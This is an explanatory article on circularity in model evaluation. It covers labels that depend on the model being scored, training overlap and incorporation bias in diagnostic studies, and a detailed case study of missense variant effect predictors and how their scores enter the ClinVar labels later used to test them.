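# Circularity between model outputs and the labels used to evaluate models

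## What happens when a model is scored against labels it helped to make?

To test a machine-learning model, evaluators collect items such as questions, x-rays, emails or DNA variants, and record an answer, called a label, for each one. The model then produces its own answers, and its score depends on how often they match the labels. Each label is meant to record a fact, called the ground truth, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether an email is spam. A label can be wrong, but evaluators cannot tell this from the score, because scoring compares the model's answers only with the labels.

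A test becomes circular when it is no longer independent of the model. The simplest case is label circularity, in which the labels depend on the output of the model under test or a related model, so the score partly measures the model's agreement with itself. Medical researchers described the problem for diagnostic tests in the 1970s, and it has since appeared in clinical genetics and in benchmarks for comparing language models.

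The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which output and label match. For yes/no questions, evaluators often split accuracy into sensitivity, the share of positive items (such as sick patients) that the model flags, and specificity, the share of negative items that it clears. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* explains that medical researchers calculate both by comparing a test with the best one currently available for the same condition, which may itself make mistakes.

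Many models give a number instead of a yes or no, and the usual score for these is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) describes it for email as the probability that a filter scores a random spam message above a random legitimate one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect filter 1. Suppose a program scores five DNA variants for how likely they are to cause disease. Experts have labeled three of them harmful, and the program gives these 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. It gives the two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2. The program puts five of the six harmful–harmless pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If an expert then notices the low score of 0.4, reconsiders, and relabels that variant harmless, all six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC rises to 1, though the program is no better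 than before.

### Four routes to a circular test

Training overlap is the most familiar source of circularity. If the test items, or close relatives of them, were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization, even if the labels are correct. Livesey and Marsh (2022), in *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*, call this "data circularity" and treat it as a central problem in testing variant effect predictors, which score how likely a DNA variant is to be harmful. They reviewed the publications behind 25 such predictors and found that the developers almost always ranked their own tool first. Overlap may not explain all of this, since developers also choose which data to test on and tune their tools with those data in view.

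When a model influences the labels, information passes from the model into the test. The leading case is in genetics, where experts who classify variants may count a predictor's score as evidence, and other researchers then test predictors against those classifications. A similar problem occurs in language-model benchmarks. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, draws on real exchanges between reviewers and authors, but two language models supplied about 34% of the answer revisions in its development and test sets, and people supplied the rest. The builders allowed the models only to split, reword and filter existing text, and forbade them to add information, which is surely less risky than letting them make up answers.

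A model can also influence a test by deciding which items are included, even if it labels none of them. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that uses language models to write exam questions about time series, discards a question template when the model expected to be weaker outscores the one expected to be stronger. Its developers say this does not affect the performance or ranking of other models. That may be true of models quite unlike those used in the filter, but for the filter models themselves, the expected order is now partly built into the exam.

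The last case is grading by a model. Open-ended answers have no fixed key, so developers ask a language model to mark them and use its verdicts as labels. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating machine-written reports, warns that the model that wrote a text increasingly also scores it. This can happen by accident, for instance when the writing and grading systems run on the same underlying model. Experiments can test whether such judges favor models like themselves.

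### Incorporation bias

In their 1978 review, *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein gave two reasons why so many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after an optimistic start. Researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients, and they had not kept the reading of the test separate from the true diagnosis. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that without this separation, bias may make a test seem more effective than it is.

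Medicine has its own words for the parts of such a study. The test under study is the index test, and the procedure that supplies the labels is the reference standard. Incorporation bias arises when the index test forms part of the reference standard. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, point out that this pushes both sensitivity and specificity up, and give an almost comically direct example. A study reported how well troponin, a protein in the blood, predicted major cardiac events. One of those events was a heart attack, which the study defined by raised troponin. (In fairness, the researchers were mainly interested in a different protein.)

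Most cases are less obvious. In a study of another blood test, for acute heart failure, two cardiologists decided which patients had the condition. The researchers correctly hid the blood test results from them but left the chest x-ray in the file. The study reported that the best clinical predictor of heart failure was an enlarged heart on the chest x-ray. Kohn and colleagues remark that this shows only how heavily the cardiologists relied on heart size. They count such failures of blinding as incorporation bias, and extend the point to any study that uses the treating doctor's final diagnosis as its standard. Such a study measures how well a test predicts what doctors will conclude, so its results reflect the doctors' judgment as much as the test's performance.

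Some of these studies are still useful if the direction of the bias is known. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that used plain x-rays to detect blocked brain shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the skull. Neurosurgeons had used the x-rays to make the diagnoses that served as labels, which inflated the test's sensitivity. Even the inflated sensitivity was inadequate, so the test can be ruled out despite the bias.

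However, excluding the index test from the reference standard can make that standard less accurate. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a trial comparing two kinds of bowel scan, describes this problem. No single test settles whether Crohn's disease is present in the small bowel, so a panel of experts has to weigh everything known about the patient. Showing the panel the scans under study makes the scans look too accurate, but withholding them may lead the panel to the wrong diagnosis. The panel could commit to a diagnosis before seeing the scans, but the trial's designers judged that impractical at their scale. Anyone who uses a model to help make labels faces the same choice between better labels and labels that are independent of the model.

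Labels can also fail to be independent of a model when the people who made them never saw its output. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels came from people reading the same image that the model received, or the source of the labels was unclear. The reviewers found no case in which a model's output had entered a human label, so this is not incorporation bias in the strict sense. But if a lesion doesn't show on the x-ray, the dentist and the model will both miss it. Mistakes that a model and the source of its labels make on the same items and in the same direction are shared errors. Addressing them requires labels from another source of information, because hiding the model's output from the dentist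 has no effect on them.

It is hard to say how much this circularity matters. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% when scored against people's readings of the same x-rays, and 47.9% when scored against a blinded reading of three-dimensional scans. The higher figure comes from only 60 teeth, and the two studies also differed in their patients and design, so Alkhattab and Bokhary offer the contrast as an illustration. They also note that a 2024 reporting guideline for AI in medical imaging replaced the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" because an assigned label may itself be uncertain.

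### The arithmetic of wrong labels

A short formula covers the case of yes/no labels. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *e₁* the share of wrong labels among the items that the model gets right, and *e₂* the share of wrong labels among the items that it gets wrong. Output and label match when both are right. They also match when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers two wrong answers must be the same answer. So:

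measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e₁*) + (1 − *a*)*e₂*

If a model has a true accuracy of 0.80 and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its score depends on which examples are mislabeled.

| Where the wrong labels fall | *e₁* | *e₂* | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on items the model gets right | 0.125 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Independently of the model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Half on its right answers, half on its mistakes | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
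| Mostly on its mistakes (shared errors) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Only on its mistakes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With the same number of bad labels, the same model can score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90. Independent label errors lower its score by six points because most of them fall on items it answered correctly, while errors the labels share with the model wrongly raise its score by two points.

The middle row marks the point beyond which a score overstates true accuracy, which happens when more than half of the wrong labels fall on the model's mistakes. Mistakes make up only a fifth of this model's answers, so labels have to be wrong more than four times as often there as elsewhere. For a model with 95% accuracy, they have to be wrong more than nineteen times as often. A score can therefore be too low even when some label errors coincide with the model's mistakes. *Challenges in the real world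 use of classification accuracy metrics* makes the same point in general terms, saying that correlated errors can raise or lower a score and that strong correlation tends to inflate it. Labels copied from the model are the extreme case, because they are wrong on exactly the answers the model gets wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the last term of the formula shrinks because two wrong answers may differ, and a wrong answer is scored as correct only if it matches a wrong label.

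Kohn and colleagues illustrate shared errors with a study of 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 of whom had whooping cough. A genetic test for the bacterium detected 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Growing the bacterium in a culture, the traditional standard, detected only eight, and the genetic test caught five of those, or 62.5%. An evaluator who trusted culture would therefore have greatly overestimated the genetic test's sensitivity. Neither test was used in the other, but infections that one test misses are more likely to escape the other too. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test appears 80% sensitive when its errors are independent of the reference's errors and 96% sensitive when the two are moderately correlated.

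If label errors are known to be independent of the model's errors, an evaluator can correct for them. An evaluator who knows that 10% of labels are wrong can invert the formula and recover the true score of 0.80 from a measured 0.74. But when the errors are shared, the same correction changes the measured score from 0.82 to 0.90, which is further from the truth. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, explicitly assume independence, and without that assumption they derive only an upper and a lower bound on the true error rate.

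Those bounds can be too wide to be useful when the model is better than its labels. Cormack and Kołcz ran into this problem with spam filters. The best filters made errors on about 0.5% of messages, while people asked to sort the same kind of mail had error rates of 3% to 7%. Against labels with 6% errors, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% would have a measured error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how its errors correlate with those in the labels. A filter with twice as many errors would have a measured rate between 5% and 7%, so it could appear to be the better of the two.

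### How a ranking flips

A flawed answer key can distort some models' scores more than others, which matters because evaluators often care less about the score itself than about which model is best. For example, suppose model A has a true accuracy of 0.80 and model B 0.82, and their errors are independent. The evaluators take 15% of their yes/no labels, chosen at random, from model A. The other 85% are correct.

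Model A matches all of the 15% of labels copied from it and 80% of the others, so it scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.83. Model B matches a copied label when both models are right (0.82 × 0.80) or both are wrong (0.18 × 0.20), which happens about 69% of the time. It therefore scores 0.15 × 0.692 + 0.85 × 0.82, or about 0.80. Model A, the weaker model, now leads by about three points. Only 3% of the labels are wrong, because model A was right about most of the items it labeled, and an auditor who found that error rate would probably have accepted the test. The two models would tie if about 6% of the labels came from model A.

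In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 Mini generate engineering questions with reference answers, tested seven models, and had three others grade the responses against those answers. They argue, as benchmark builders sometimes do, that errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally" and so cannot distort the ranking. That holds if every model is equally likely to share GPT-5 Mini's mistakes, but one of the seven was GPT-5, which comes from the same company and model family and may be more likely to share them. GPT-5 came first, with 4.48 out of 5 against 4.31 for the runner-up. It may well have been the best of the seven at engineering, but the equal-errors argument cannot establish that.

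Naser and colleagues looked for items on which the strongest models scored poorly, because a capable model would answer correctly and lose marks if the reference were wrong. They found that only 1.7% of items fit this pattern. The strong models came from three different companies, so their agreement with the references is some evidence that the references are correct. But this check would miss any errors that the strong models share with GPT-5 Mini.

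However, there is evidence that rankings often survive wrong labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models can write code that runs within set limits of time and memory, reports that very few pairs of models changed places even when around 15% of its labels were deliberately corrupted. The paper explains that a wrong label is wrong for every model, so much of the damage cancels when models are compared. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows which models' mistakes they match. In the example of models A and B, wrong labels making up only 3% of the total were enough to change the ranking, because all of them matched one model's mistakes.

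Medical researchers have unintentionally made unfair comparisons of this kind. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for dangerous infections in newborns. In 10 of them, the rival marker, such as C-reactive protein, was part of the reference diagnosis, which put procalcitonin at a disadvantage.

Label errors can also favor one model over another even if no one copied a label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports on mislabeled items in ten standard test sets. On those items, larger models scored higher than smaller ones against the original, wrong labels but lower against the corrected ones. Larger models may be better at learning the labelers' habits, including the bad ones. With slightly more label errors, the standard accuracy score would have favored the wrong model.

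### Inflation without a wrong label

A model's score can be inflated even when every label is correct, if its outputs help decide which items stay in the test. Suppose a test should contain 100 positive items, and the model catches 75 of them. Experts label 80 of the items unaided because the evidence is clear. The other 20 are doubtful, and the experts label one as positive only if the model also classifies it as positive; otherwise they drop it. If the model catches 15 of the doubtful items, the experts drop the other five, and the model scores 75 out of 95, or 79%. Rechecking the remaining labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct. The inflation is larger if the doubtful items are also harder for the model. If it catches 65 of the 80 clear items and 10 of the 20 doubtful ones, its true sensitivity is still 75%, but it scores 75 out of 90, or 83%.

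Kohn and colleagues call the medical counterpart partial verification bias. It arises when doctors order the definitive test more often for patients whose index test is positive, and the study includes only patients who had the definitive test. In their extreme example, a study of children found that pain in the lower right abdomen was 96% sensitive and only 5% specific as a sign of appendicitis, meaning that nearly every child in the study without appendicitis also had the pain. But all 1,366 children had undergone surgery, and children without that pain rarely did. Leaving them out raised the measured sensitivity and lowered the specificity. This pattern is common. *Diagnostic value of C-reactive protein to rule out infectious complications* covers a set of studies in which, for the most part, only patients with raised blood markers or suspicious symptoms were scanned, and only one study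 kept the blood test out of the reference diagnosis.

A machine translation study involves both bad labels and selective scoring, and makes it possible to separate their effects. In *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026) studied translations of a Korean royal journal written in Chinese characters. Personal names are the hard part, so the translation system looks up their readings in a library and instructs the model to use them. Without expert labels, the obvious way to check the names is against the same library. But the library gives one official's name as "Chim-yeol" when it was actually Sim-yeol, so a model that follows the instruction and writes the wrong name gets full marks, while one that writes the correct name loses them. Compared with the wording of human translators, labels from the library understated accuracy by about two points for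 the weakest of four models and seven for the strongest.

Wrong readings distorted the scores less than the choice of which names to score. When the system supplied a name that experts had also marked, its reading agreed with the human translation 97.8% of the time. One model scored 0.944 on only the names the system had supplied to it, 0.765 on all the names experts had marked, and 0.348 on the expert-marked names the system had never supplied. Part of the drop reflects difficulty, because that last group contains more obscure people. But the same model scored 0.342 on that group without the library. The library had improved results for the names it contained and done almost nothing for the others, which a test of only the names in the library could not have shown.

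## What did geneticists find when they first looked for circularity in their tools?

Everyone carries thousands of missense variants, DNA changes that each swap one amino acid for another in a protein. Most are rare, so a laboratory that finds one in a patient may never have seen it before. An experiment could show whether the variant damages the protein, but *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets* (2017) notes that suitable experiments exist for only a minority of proteins and are often too expensive for routine use. Without better evidence, the laboratory has to report a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), one it cannot call either pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign.

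Variant effect predictors give such variants a score within seconds. SIFT, one of the oldest, compares a protein with related proteins. If they all have the same amino acid at some position, a change there is suspicious. Other predictors add the chemistry of the amino acids or the shape of the protein. For many predictors, developers also supply variants with known labels, and a program works out which features best separate the pathogenic ones from the benign.

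The examples come from a few large collections, such as the Human Gene Mutation Database and ClinVar, a public database of classifications submitted mainly by testing laboratories. Evaluators also need labeled variants to test a predictor, and they have usually taken them from the same collections.

### The same variants in training and test

By 2015, laboratories had many predictors to choose from but little idea which would do best on new variants. In *The Evaluation of Tools Used to Predict the Impact of Missense Variants*, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) tried to find out by running ten tools on five datasets of labeled variants (HumVar, ExoVar, VariBench, predictSNP and SwissVar). They concluded that two kinds of circularity were distorting such comparisons.

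Type 1 circularity, the simplest form of training overlap, occurs when the same variants appear in both a tool's training data and the data used to test it. For example, one version of the popular tool PolyPhen-2 was trained on HumVar, one of the five datasets. Grimm and colleagues therefore made versions of VariBench, predictSNP and SwissVar without the variants that overlapped with training data.

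Qorri, Takács and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, later measured how such a filter changes the scores. They collected 1,053 variants that expert panels had classified, in 21 genes. They removed every variant that any of seven tools had trained on, along with some benign variants from two genes to balance the numbers, which left 404. The median AUROC of the seven tools was 0.87 on the full set and 0.81 on the filtered one.

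The overlap also affected the ranking. On the clean variants, SNPs&GO and PMut were nearly tied, with 75.7% and 75.5% correct. On the full set, PMut led by 82.8% to 80.6%. The full set includes the clean variants, so these figures understate how much better PMut did on the rest, where it must have been right about 87% of the time. The overlap may not explain all of that gap, because variants that entered training data early may also be the clear-cut ones.

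Type 1 circularity does not always determine which tool scores best. Ghosh, Oak and Plon (2017), in *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation*, compared 25 tools on ClinVar variants, then repeated the comparison on sets of 6,949 and 5,102 variants that were too new for most of the tools to have trained on. The order of the top five tools barely changed, and REVEL stayed first. Memorized variants can determine which of two closely matched tools scores higher, as with PMut and SNPs&GO, but they do not seem to explain why the best tools of 2017 outperformed the rest.

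### A tool that scored the protein instead of the variant

Type 2 circularity is a less obvious problem that remains after repeated variants are removed. It occurs when the training data contain different variants of the same proteins as the test data. A tool can then do well by learning which proteins have mostly harmful variants in the training data, even if it has no information about the specific variant being tested. Grimm and colleagues found their clearest case in a tool called FatHMM-W.

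Shihab, Gough and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting the Functional, Molecular, and Phenotypic Consequences of Amino Acid Substitutions*, had introduced FatHMM in two versions. The unweighted version scores a substitution by how common the old and new amino acids are at that position in related proteins. The weighted version, FatHMM-W, adjusts this score according to how many disease-causing and how many neutral variants are already on record for that protein or its relatives. In one of the developers' own tests, the unweighted version reached 71% accuracy, slightly below SIFT's 74%, while the weights made FatHMM-W competitive with the leading tools.

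FatHMM-W also looked excellent on the filtered version of VariBench, where type 1 circularity should no longer have helped it. But 94.8% of the variants there were in proteins whose variants all had the same label, so knowing one variant's label was enough to know the rest in that protein. This happens easily because collectors tend to take pathogenic variants from well-studied disease genes and neutral ones from the general population, where they are scattered over many other genes.

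To see how well a tool could perform using this alone, Grimm and colleagues built a predictor that scores a variant only by a vote among the other labeled variants of the same protein. If a protein has twelve known variants and all are pathogenic, the thirteenth gets the highest possible score. The predictor outperformed FatHMM-W, even though it ignores where the variant falls in the protein and what it changes.

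The vote is hard to beat because 94.8% of the variants are in one-label proteins. If it has at least one labeled example from every protein in the dataset, it gets all of those variants right, and guessing at random on the remaining 5.2% brings its accuracy to about 97.4%. A tool that relies on features of the variants themselves is unlikely to match that, so a dataset of this kind favors the tool whose predictions are closest to the vote's.

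Grimm and colleagues then looked at proteins that had both pathogenic and benign variants. In these proteins, the labels of the other variants are a much weaker guide to whether a given variant is pathogenic, and FatHMM-W lost its lead. An evaluator who had only removed the repeated variants would have recommended FatHMM-W as the most accurate tool.

One can object that a protein's record is good evidence, because some proteins tolerate change much better than others. Ghosh and colleagues also concede that a test set with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants in each gene may not resemble nature. If laboratories received variants in the same mix as VariBench, FatHMM-W would work well for them.

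Doctors usually need to tell harmful variants from harmless ones within a single gene. If they suspect cystic fibrosis, for example, they already know to examine CFTR, and a tool that labels every CFTR variant harmful doesn't help them. *SAV-Pred* (2023), which presents a predictor for diseases covered by newborn screening, reports AUROC separately for each protein. In CFTR, FatHMM scored 0.516, barely better than guessing, while SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and two other established tools scored between 0.68 and 0.73. FatHMM was also close to 0.5 in several other proteins, though it reached 0.80 in one.

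Other groups have found the same weakness. Ghosh and colleagues compared results on an unbalanced dataset with results on a balanced set of 4,192 variants, in which each gene had equal numbers of benign and pathogenic variants. FatHMM performed worse on the balanced set. Three newer tools, MetaSVM, MetaLR and M-CAP, also showed signs of type 2 circularity.

*Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* (2024) reports its results as a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for guessing. In a test with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, a tool that gets 10% of each wrong has an MCC of 0.8. FatHMM scored 0.327 on proteins whose variants all had the same label and 0.183 on proteins with both pathogenic and benign variants. The two sets come from different sources, so the mix of labels may not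 account for the whole drop. But the mixed set was not harder for every tool, since VariPred, which the paper introduces, scored higher on it (0.466) than on the other set.

### Why combining tools can make it worse

Since predictors use different information, it makes sense to combine them. A meta-predictor takes other tools' scores as input and learns how much weight to give each one. REVEL, the leader in the 2017 comparison, uses scores from 13 of the 25 tools it was compared with. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 174 predictors and found that about 30% use at least one score from a tool trained on pathogenicity labels.

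This can introduce circularity indirectly. Suppose a developer tests a meta-predictor on 1,000 variants, none of which are in its training data, but one of its component tools was trained on 300 of them and labels all 300 correctly. The component is right on 80% of the variants it was not trained on, so it gets 300 + 560 = 860 of the test variants right, and a meta-predictor that copied it would score 86%. Checking the meta-predictor's own training data would not reveal the cause.

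The overlap can also make the tool itself worse. If the meta-predictor is trained on variants that a component has memorized, that component will look more reliable than it is, and the meta-predictor will give it too much weight when scoring new variants.

Type 2 circularity passes into meta-predictors in the same way, because a score from FatHMM-W already contains the protein's record. Grimm and colleagues warned that meta-predictors may look better than their components because they accumulate the circularity of all of them. Some meta-predictors have since been built from other meta-predictors. Bulloni and colleagues give the example of MetaRNN, which combines 16 scores, including those of REVEL and M-CAP. To rule out overlap, an evaluator would need the training data of every tool at every level, which developers do not always publish.

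Heijl, Vroling and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the gap*, tried to measure the inflation directly. They worked for Bio-Prodict, which was developing its own predictor, so they had an interest in showing that existing methods were flawed. They built a meta-predictor modeled on REVEL and set some genes aside for a final test. They divided the remaining variants into a training set and a validation set, which developers use to check progress and choose settings. When the same genes could appear in both sets, the MCC was 0.88 on the validation set but 0.64 on the genes set aside. When they kept the genes in the training and validation sets separate, the validation and final test scores no longer differed significantly.

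A developer who trusts a circular test may choose the worse version of a tool, as well as overrate it. Heijl and colleagues ran 100 rounds of automatic tuning, trying different settings for the meta-predictor. When variants were split at random, settings that raised the validation score tended to lower the score on unseen genes (a correlation of −0.52). When the split kept genes apart, the two scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.998).

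The 0.64 figure may not be right for a laboratory. It could be too low, because laboratories mostly study genes with many known variants, and a tool can legitimately learn from those. It could also be too high, because splitting the data by gene only keeps the test genes out of the training data for a meta-predictor's last layer. Some of the component tools had themselves learned from labeled variants, possibly including variants in the genes that Heijl and colleagues set aside.

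Recent work still finds a gap between a tool's scores on familiar and new variants. In *AnnotateMissense*, Muneeb and Ascher (2026) trained a meta-predictor on 132,714 ClinVar variants using 303 features, including the scores of many earlier tools. It reached an MCC of 0.94 in cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, but only 0.76 on 298,353 variants from a newer release of ClinVar. The error rate rose from roughly 3% to 12%.

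They also retrained the model without the earlier predictors and without data on how common each variant is in the population. In cross-validation, the best MCC fell to 0.76. Circularity is not the only explanation for this drop, since both kinds of feature carry real information about disease. The test on newer variants is better evidence because it used the full model, though newer variants may also be harder to classify. Muneeb and Ascher rightly describe the result as agreement with later clinical labels rather than independent clinical validation.

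### Overlap is a different problem from label circularity

Type 1 and type 2 circularity are both forms of training overlap, which is a different problem from label circularity. If perfect experts had labeled every variant in VariBench without seeing any predictor's score, the protein vote would still have beaten FatHMM-W. Conversely, even if an evaluator removed every shared variant and gene, the labels might still depend on the predictor.

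The usual remedy for type 1 circularity, testing on newer variants, may make label circularity worse. Newer variants are less likely to be in a tool's training data, but the people who classified them are more likely to have seen that tool's score. In 2017 Ghosh and colleagues argued that this hardly mattered, because the guidelines then in force gave predictors little weight. In 2025 *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, which also excluded variants with earlier labels, acknowledged that predictors might have influenced the most recent classifications, because newer recommendations gave some scores more weight.

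## How do predictors enter the expert labels used to test them?

In 2015, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) published the rules that clinical laboratories use to classify variants. The rules list 28 kinds of evidence, such as experiments on the protein or the variant's frequency in the population, and give each a code. Two of the codes, PP3 and BP4, let laboratories count a predictor's score as evidence that a variant is pathogenic or benign, respectively. Both codes originally carried the lowest weight, called "supporting".

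The 2015 rules combine codes using a table of permitted combinations, but a later points system is easier to follow. Laner's teaching slides, *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (2026), give one point for supporting evidence of harm, two for moderate, four for strong and eight for very strong. A variant with ten points or more is pathogenic, one with six to nine is likely pathogenic, and one with zero to five is a VUS. Benign evidence subtracts points, and a low enough total makes a variant likely benign or benign.

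### How one point changes a label

Suppose a laboratory finds a missense variant that lies in a part of the protein where harmful variants cluster (code PM1, two points). Another change to the same amino acid is known to cause disease (PM5, two points), and the variant is missing from population databases (PM2, which many laboratories now count as one point). The total is five, so the variant is classified as a VUS. The laboratory then looks up the variant's REVEL score, which is high, and adds PP3 (one point). The total is now six, so the variant is classified as likely pathogenic.

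The point system starts each variant at a 10% chance of being pathogenic, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08. Five points bring the chance to 81% and six bring it to 90%, the minimum for "likely pathogenic", so the predictor's modest evidence is enough to change the label.

The laboratory submits its classification to ClinVar. Later, an evaluator testing REVEL downloads the database, counts pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants as positives and benign and likely benign ones as negatives, and leaves out every VUS. REVEL gives this variant a high score, so it gets credit for a correct answer. If REVEL had given it a low score, the variant would have remained a VUS and the evaluator would have dropped it. The variant could therefore only improve REVEL's result, which is the dropped-item effect that can inflate measured performance even when every label is correct.

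### Removing the predictor's evidence

In *Evaluating the impact of in silico predictors on clinical variant classification*, Wilcox, Sarmady and colleagues (2021) studied 727 missense variants to find out how often this happens. Nearly all came from expert panels of the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that sets standards for classifying variants. The panels had recorded every code they applied, so Wilcox and colleagues could delete PP3 or BP4 and reclassify the variant from the remaining evidence.

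| Original class | Code removed | Variants with that code | Variants that changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | PP3 | 149 | 21 (14%), to likely pathogenic |
| Likely pathogenic | PP3 | 147 | 36 (24%), to VUS |
| Likely benign | BP4 | 14 | 9 (64%), to VUS |
| Benign | BP4 | 7 | 0 |

According to the journal version (2022), the panels applied one of the two codes to 55% of the variants, and the code changed the class of 15% of those. The figure for likely benign variants was 64%, but it comes from only 14 cases. It is high because two supporting codes are enough to make a variant likely benign under the 2015 rules, so removing one often undoes the classification.

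Most benchmarks group pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants together, so the 21 that moved between those classes would not affect a predictor's score. The 36 likely pathogenic variants that became VUS would affect it, because without PP3 they would not have been in a benchmark. They make up 17% of the 215 likely pathogenic variants. No variants moved from the pathogenic side to the benign side, so in these data, predictors mainly affected which variants had a usable label.

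The size of the effect depends on how many similar variants are missing from the pathogenic labels. The panels classified 404 variants as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and 36 of these needed PP3. Suppose a predictor catches all 36 and 80% of the other 368 (294 variants). Its measured sensitivity is 330 out of 404, or 82%. If it catches three-quarters of the harmful variants in the borderline group, another 12 are still VUS, and its true sensitivity is 330 out of 416, or 79%. If it catches only half, another 36 are still VUS, and its true sensitivity is 75%. The panels used several predictors, but this calculation assumes they always used the one under test. The inflation for any one tool is therefore probably smaller, though many tools rely on similar data and tend to agree.

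Some of the 36 labels may also be wrong. A variant that drops out of "likely pathogenic" when it loses one point had six points, which gives it about a 10% chance of being harmless. On that basis, three or four of the 36 would be harmless variants that a predictor mistook for damaging ones, and a benchmark using these labels would count the same mistake as correct.

*The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation* (Nelson, Niaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger and more recent set of variants from the same panels. Of 721 pathogenic or likely pathogenic missense variants with predictor scores, 629 still qualified without PP3, so about 13% had depended on it, similar to the 9% in the earlier data.

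Wilcox and colleagues also used the panels' records to build a fairer test. They kept 167 pathogenic and 70 benign variants whose class did not depend on PP3 or BP4, and ran four predictors on them. REVEL and VEST performed well enough to count as moderate evidence and FATHMM only as supporting evidence, while MPC did not reach even the supporting level for both pathogenic and benign variants. The set left out the likely pathogenic and likely benign classes, where the harder cases tend to be, and Wilcox and colleagues had not ruled out that the predictors had been trained on some of the 237 variants. Other geneticists have since tested predictors on labels that exclude predictor evidence.

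### How predictors came to count for more

The 2015 rules gave predictors little weight partly because nobody had measured how much they deserved. Laboratories were supposed to consult several tools and apply PP3 only if the tools agreed, but the rules did not specify which tools to use or what score was high enough. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) set out to determine score thresholds for 13 tools, and the weight each threshold deserved, in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*.

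Their measure was the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a score is among pathogenic variants with how common it is among benign ones. If 20% of pathogenic variants and 4% of benign variants score around 0.8, a score of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 5. Multiplying the odds that a variant is pathogenic by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the score.

Pejaver and colleagues used gnomAD, a database of DNA from the general population, to estimate that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. The points system had used 10%. A variant with a lower starting probability needs stronger evidence to reach the same final certainty, so they raised the ratio required at each level.

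| Strength of evidence | Points | Ratio required if 10% are pathogenic | Ratio required if 4.41% are pathogenic | Lowest REVEL score that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 2.406 | 0.644 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 5.790 | 0.773 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 33.53 | 0.932 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 1,124 | none |

Each ratio is the square of the one above it. A score that just qualifies as strong raises the chance that a variant is pathogenic from 4.4% to 61%, a large increase but still far from enough for a diagnosis.

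Pejaver and colleagues found the cut-offs by moving a window along each tool's scale. At each score, they collected at least 100 labeled ClinVar variants with nearby scores, counted how many were pathogenic, and adjusted for pathogenic variants being much more common in ClinVar than in the population. A score qualified as a cut-off only if the ratio stayed high enough at that score and all higher ones, with a margin for chance.

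Very high scores from REVEL, BayesDel, MutPred2 and VEST4 could provide strong evidence that a variant is harmful. ClinGen therefore recommended that laboratories choose one tool in advance and count its score for up to four points toward pathogenic or two toward benign. For example, a variant with PM5 and PM2 has three points. A very high REVEL score could raise it only to four points, a VUS, under the 2015 rules, but raises it to seven, which is likely pathogenic, under the new recommendation.

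The calibration also showed that some of the older evidence was poor. At the cut-offs their developers recommended, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD did not qualify even as supporting evidence. CADD's usual cut-off of 20 flagged 65% of the rare variants in gnomAD, and a score of 20 was moderate evidence that a variant was benign. A laboratory that used this cut-off could have added one point toward pathogenic when it should have subtracted two. Pejaver and colleagues suggested re-examining ClinVar variants for which such scores had been decisive.

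They took more care over circularity than most earlier evaluators. Starting from the December 2019 version of ClinVar, they removed common variants, VUS, conflicting classifications and entries with no details of their review. Where training data were available, they also removed variants used to train the tools or the tools inside meta-predictors. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes. They then checked the cut-offs on 9,114 variants added to ClinVar during 2020, and nearly all of the ratios were as high as required.

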